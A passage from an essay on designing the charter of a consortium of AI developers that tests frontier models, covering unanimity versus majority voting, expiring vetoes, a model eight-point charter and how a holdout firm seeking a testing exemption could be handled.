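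A consortium could use different voting rules for different questions. Maggi and Morelli show that when members care about the future, but not very much, it can be best to require unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for technical ones. An outvoted member has more to gain by defying a high-stakes decision, so majority rule fails first on those issues. The European Union does roughly this, requiring unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members and using majority voting for most other business.

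When members can veto founding questions but not technical ones, it is hard to decide which questions are technical. The benchmark that defines a frontier model, for example, is a technical measure that also determines which companies have to take the test. A firm with a veto over founding questions will try to classify as many questions as it can as founding. The charter therefore needs to list which questions belong in each category and appoint someone other than the members to settle disputes about the list.

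Another option is to let the veto expire. Maggi and Morelli note that the standards organisation ISO moved from unanimity to majority rule in the 1970s. In their model, an organisation may make this change as it grows, but it never returns to unanimity. Members with a veto could refuse to give it up later, so the founders would do better to set an expiry date in the charter, for example by requiring unanimity for only the first two years. New members could then see how the others behave before having to trust them.

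### A model charter and one holdout

A charter for six firms might combine these rules as follows.

1. **Start.** All six firms have until 1 March to sign. After that, the pact takes effect once five have signed. Nobody may change the text between the first signature and the start.
2. **Votes.** Each corporate group has one vote, and so does an independent chair. Technical tests need five of the seven votes. Founding questions, which are the purpose of the body, these voting rules, the definition of a frontier model and any duty to slow down, need every member firm.
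3. **Objections.** A member may delay a technical test once, for 30 days, by publishing its reasons and a repair that would apply to all.
4. **Deadline.** If the board has not voted on a test within 90 days of the first draft, the chair's latest draft applies for one year.
5. **Side demands.** No member may make its vote conditional on another matter. A published formula governs help with audited testing costs, and every exemption lapses after a year unless the board renews it.
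6. **Certificate.** Only members whose models have passed may use the certificate. Any developer may join on the same terms.
7. **Exit.** A member must give twelve months' notice. During that time it follows the rules already in force and cannot vote on new ones.
8. **Disputes.** An arbitrator decides any complaint that the board has not settled in 60 days, and any dispute about whether a question is technical.

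Suppose firm F refuses to sign unless its next model is exempt from testing. The other five firms can start the pact without F after 1 March, but all five must then sign, so any one of them could make its own demand. The ban on changing the text is meant to leave that firm with a choice between signing and losing the pact. The ban works only as long as the other four refuse to reopen the text, and Barrett observes that parties to real agreements often renegotiate.

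If firm F signs and then votes against the test, it loses by six votes to one. It can object and delay the test by 30 days, which is useful if the test is faulty. If it then asks for another legal review, the default still takes effect on day 90. If it claims that the test is a founding question, the arbitrator decides whether it is one. If it gives notice that it is leaving, it must still take the existing tests for a year.

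After that year F can leave, and whether it can extract a concession depends on how much the certificate earns it. Suppose testing costs F $9 million a year. If the certificate brings in $12 million from customers who insist on it, F will stay without a concession. If it brings in only $6 million, F is $3 million a year better off outside, and the other five must either give F something worth at least that much or continue without F.

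F also keeps its veto over founding questions as long as it remains a member. If the other five later want to add a duty to slow down, F can refuse or ask for its exemption again.
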